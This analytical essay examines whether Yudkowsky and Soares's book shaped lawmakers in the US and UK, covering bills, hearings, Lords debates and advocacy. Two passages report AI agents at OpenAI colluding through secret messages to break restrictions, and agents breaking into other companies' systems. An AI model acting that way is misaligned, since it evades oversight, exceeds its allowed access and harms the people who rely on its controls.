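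Other critics objected to the focus on extinction itself and thought that politicians should worry about something else. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* complained that the book barely mentions climate change. *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, a blog post from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, mocked Sanders for taking fears of an apocalypse seriously. Milton Mueller, a scholar of technology policy at Georgia Tech, was not reviewing the book, but TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar* reports that he believes the story of extinction distracts from practical problems, which call for targeted rules.

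Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, which is also not about the book, takes a milder position. It approves of policymakers' turn toward more urgent risks at the 2025 Paris AI summit, but says it is crucial that they understand the threat from more advanced systems.

James Ball disliked nearly everything about the book. Above his review, *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), the *Spectator* summarised the book as "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". Yet Ball began by saying that although most people who scream that the sky is falling can safely be ignored, Yudkowsky is "not most people", because he took superintelligence seriously early on and helped Google DeepMind's founders meet their first funder. This history protected Yudkowsky from the quick dismissal that advocates of caution fear, which an unknown author with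 the same title might not have escaped.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, agreed with the book's message but made the clearest complaint about its tone. He had imagined a masterpiece that would jolt everyone awake and lead to "concrete policy action", and concluded in his Transformer review that this was not that book. According to thezvi's roundup, he found the style painful to read, and another reader complained about the number of parables. These are objections to clumsy writing, and a book can state a frightening conclusion plainly without parables. Marche compared the authors to students on mushrooms, which comes closer to the reaction that cautious advocates predict, but he was reviewing for general readers, not advising officials.

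## What have serving politicians said and done, and how much is due to the book?

Before the book came out in September 2025, several American politicians were already warning that people could lose control of AI. Any claim that the book changed minds in government has to take those earlier statements into account.

### Before the book

Yudkowsky and Soares list some of these early statements in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the book's website. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking for policies to avert "potential doomsday scenarios". In 2024 Donald Trump, then running for president, repeated other people's prediction that AI "takes over the human race". That September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told a hearing that AI as smart as a person might be one to three years away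 and would be able to deceive and manipulate people.

At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until "we know it's safe". Members of both parties also insisted that the United States must lead, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

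Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, testified at that hearing. A LessWrong commentary, *Congress Asks Better Questions*, praised much of what he said but complained that he kept pulling back from the most alarming points and emphasizing lesser ones. Much like the official at Soares's dinner, some of the legislators were blunter than the expert informing them.

That summer, in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, Senator Bernie Sanders said that very knowledgeable people feared humans would be unable to control AI. He said he had spoken to one of them, whom he would not name, two hours earlier. But he called the division of AI's profits between workers and owners the most important issue, and he raised loss of control only after wages, loneliness and lost jobs.

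Some members of Congress had by then read the book before publication, but there is no evidence that these speakers had. Their statements show that a politician could talk about AI taking over without citing a book for support. None of them was yet asking for a ban on superintelligence.

### Brad Sherman's hearing and bill

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has the clearest link to the book of any legislator. He held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026, recommended it, and complained that AI companies were not focused on the issue it raises. He was the only serving official in the highlights that MIRI listed two months later.

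In late February Sherman mentioned the book again while promoting a bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. According to his office's page on the bill, the book's title summarizes the risk, and Sherman consulted Soares in developing the bill. No other legislation is as directly connected to either author.

The bill is modest. It would authorize federal research grants and set up a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, to find ways to detect and prevent AI systems that form their own goals. Sherman wants to spend "a few million" dollars on this. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" calls on governments to halt the technology, but Sherman, who took Soares's advice, does not expect even a pause. He recalls that Elon Musk and others asked for a six-month pause in 2023, and adds that it "didn't happen, nor is any future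 pause likely."

Soares had criticized the drafters of SB 1047 for asking for mild rules and keeping quiet about extinction. Sherman's request is milder than theirs, but he is open about his fear. He compares humanity's position to that of the Neanderthals when our ancestors arrived, and faults the industry for studying moderate harms, such as risks to privacy, instead of catastrophic ones. So a politician can accept the book's warning without accepting the policy that Yudkowsky and Soares think follows from it.

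Sherman had also held these views for more than twenty years. At a House hearing on nanotechnology in April 2003, he asked the witnesses when AI would surpass human intelligence. They answered 25 to 45 years, according to *House Science Committee*, a summary of the hearing. He discussed the subject in a commencement address at UCLA in 2005 and again in 2026, according to his office's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*.

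Sherman (2007) gave the fullest early version of his warning in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "Creating a Successor Species". He called engineered intelligence more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons and described how intelligent computers would help people build still more intelligent ones. He argued that a malevolent computer would be dangerous even in a box, because somebody would sell it hands in return for a good stock tip. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about sealed data centers. Sherman (2019) submitted much the same warning to the House science committee in *Engineered Intelligence*.

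Even the aims of the 2026 bill are old. It would fund methods to prevent "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation" and self-replication. The satirical site Wonkette, in *Brad Sherman*, had already mocked Sherman for hoping that researchers would make superintelligent computers "avoid self-awareness ... and ambition".

The book therefore did not convert Sherman, but it gave him something to hold up, and Soares helped with the drafting. It may also have affected when he acted, although AI had improved so much by 2026 that he had other reasons to act then. The episode fits better with Soares's belief that sympathetic officials are waiting for others to join them. People who feared superintelligence had largely overlooked Sherman, partly because they had mostly ruled out political advocacy for years.

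### Bernie Sanders's ban

Sanders went much further than Sherman, but his connection to the book is looser because Yudkowsky and Soares were among several people who had his attention. In early 2026 the two joined other researchers to brief him on superintelligence. Sanders released a nine-minute video of the meeting, and a two-minute excerpt went viral. Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the nonprofit Palisade Research, also appeared in a viral video with Sanders about superhuman AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

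On September 3 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Casar unveiled the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department wrote safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before deployment. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

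The bill's prohibition is broader than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The book's definition is much narrower. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban "precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

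The bill's international policy is close to the book's. The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the bill differs from the book in the order of steps, because it would impose a pause at home without waiting for other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to that.

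Sanders and Casar justified their proposed ban with recent events. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention the book. It describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if safeguards fell behind, and accuse all three companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

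Their supporters included Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. In the Associated Press story that Fortune published as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying he preferred "a more measured approach". Steinhauser has called the AI race reckless, so even people who want to end the race disagree about the bill.

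The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. On November 18, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed seven AI proposals before Congress. Most were more modest than a pause, and only the Sanders–Casar ban was much more ambitious. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

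They would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. At the United Nations the week of the unveiling, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He had known since at least 2024 that some people expected AI to take over the human race, so he was opposing controls despite having heard the warning.

Sanders probably learned something from Yudkowsky and Soares. Their briefing came after an interview in which he put control near the end of his worries and before a bill that put it first. But an unnamed expert had already raised the danger with him, and by September the companies were supplying new evidence of it themselves. A book tour may have helped Yudkowsky and Soares get the meeting, but nothing in the public record shows that Sanders relied on the book.

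### The House of Lords and ControlAI

British politicians spoke more openly about extinction than most members of Congress had, but the book's influence on them is harder to trace. The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, held two short debates on advanced AI in January 2026. Nobody named the book in either, though several speakers thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators directly on extinction risk and seeks a ban on superintelligence.

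Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on January 8. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he thanked ControlAI for help with his speech and asked the government to publicly recognize that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, also talked about extinction. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, from the governing Labour Party, credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight.

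Fairfax, like Sherman, had worried about this for decades. He told the committee that he first spoke about it in the Lords in his twenties, after reading *The Silicon Idol*, by an Oxford astrophysicist. A book did influence at least one politician in this debate, but it was not *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that developers grow modern AI rather than build it piece by piece, and so do not understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the problem the same way. She might have got this explanation from them, from ControlAI, whose help she acknowledged later in the month, or from almost anyone who explains AI to politicians, so the similarity is weak evidence that the book influenced her.

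On January 29 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He too thanked ControlAI. According to Hansard (2026), ten members made speeches before the minister replied, and about half supported a moratorium or prohibition. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford called it the only safe way forward.

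Most of the peers who doubted a moratorium accepted the danger. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko said it would be unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission and a public consultation, which would also consider giving the government's AI Security Institute legal powers to test companies' models. Lord Patel wanted measured regulation and cooperation with other countries. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, the exception, did not think anyone should suppress the AI revolution.

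Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligence would need fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be easier to hide, so North Korea or al-Qaeda could develop it while the West restricted itself. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, not unilateral limits, but secret development would be a problem for either. Goldsmith had suggested a partial answer three weeks earlier. The most advanced systems depend on chips that only a few specialized machines can make, and the chips go into large data centers, so governments have places to look. This approach would work less well if a future method needed far less computing power.

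The ministers adopted neither a ban nor a moratorium. On January 8 Lord Leong said that safety was "not about stopping progress" but about keeping human control. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying to Hunt, said that existing regulators would oversee most AI where people use it, and that she could not speculate about further legislation. Fairfax and Foster had asked for formal recognition of extinction risk, but neither minister gave it.

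ControlAI's influence is much easier to see than the book's, because the speakers acknowledged it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties backed ControlAI's campaign. In Canada, a single employee has met a large share of Parliament: Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing more than 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each since July 2025. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement.

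These results suggest that blunt framing in general can win politicians' support, since ControlAI also tells them that AI could cause extinction. But members of the Lords are not elected, and signing a campaign statement is easier than voting for a law that an industry opposes.

### September 2026 in Congress

The largest reaction in Washington came a year after publication, and was prompted by a warning from Jacob Coxon rather than the book. Coxon had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, and had given up his shares in the company to speak. On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

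*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu of California promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee on AI, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, called for prudent policymaking and said "we need AI to flourish".

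Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them on a data center bill. Many Democrats said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, as they then did.

A senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that anyone who brought such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". Advocates of caution say such predictions have this effect. The same lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly so that their own staff would not need to spend time learning about it. Solender reported dozens of members on the other side, but people who quietly dismiss a warning have less reason to post about it.

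Some critics on the left thought the reaction was the problem. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called mass panic the worst setting for sound policy and asked why Congress did not use existing laws. They suspected that AI companies wanted a slowdown for financial reasons, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the biggest firms coordinate a slowdown.

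That suspicion had spread by late October, when lawmakers in both parties were tired of hearing about catastrophe from AI executives, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Yet a month earlier Khanna had called for an urgent agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, so he distrusted the executives without dismissing the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares may escape some of this resentment because they do not sell AI.

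### What else could explain the change?

Coxon's claim was milder than the book's. He said that AI developers believed AI could kill everyone, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that it would. The difference in response must therefore come mostly from who was speaking and when. Reuters, in a story that BNN Bloomberg published as *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), found the reaction to Coxon broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Since those warnings also came from insiders, an insider's authority explains only part of the response to Coxon. He spoke after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so legislators could connect his prediction to something that had already happened.

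Even this reaction was only partly new. Senator Ted Cruz, who had once asked Musk somewhat dismissively about killer robots, responded by describing legislation on "catastrophic risks" he was preparing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Someone who looked only at September's statements would wrongly credit Coxon with prompting the bill, and it is just as easy to make the same mistake about the book.

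The book could still have influenced what officials did later. They don't always say where they got an idea, and some who praised the book privately in 2025 may have acted on it afterward. But its influence is hard to separate from that of a larger effort to tell the public about superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that this effort included the documentary *The AI Doc*, whose trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. Yudkowsky appears in the film, so a legislator could have learned the argument from him there rather than from the book.

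ControlAI might be able to separate some of these causes. Its Canadian briefings began two months before the book came out and continued for more than a year afterward. If its staff recorded how each lawmaker responded, they could check whether lawmakers became more receptive after September 2025, and whether those who had heard of the book were more receptive than those who had not. A change over time would be weak evidence without the second comparison, because AI was improving throughout.
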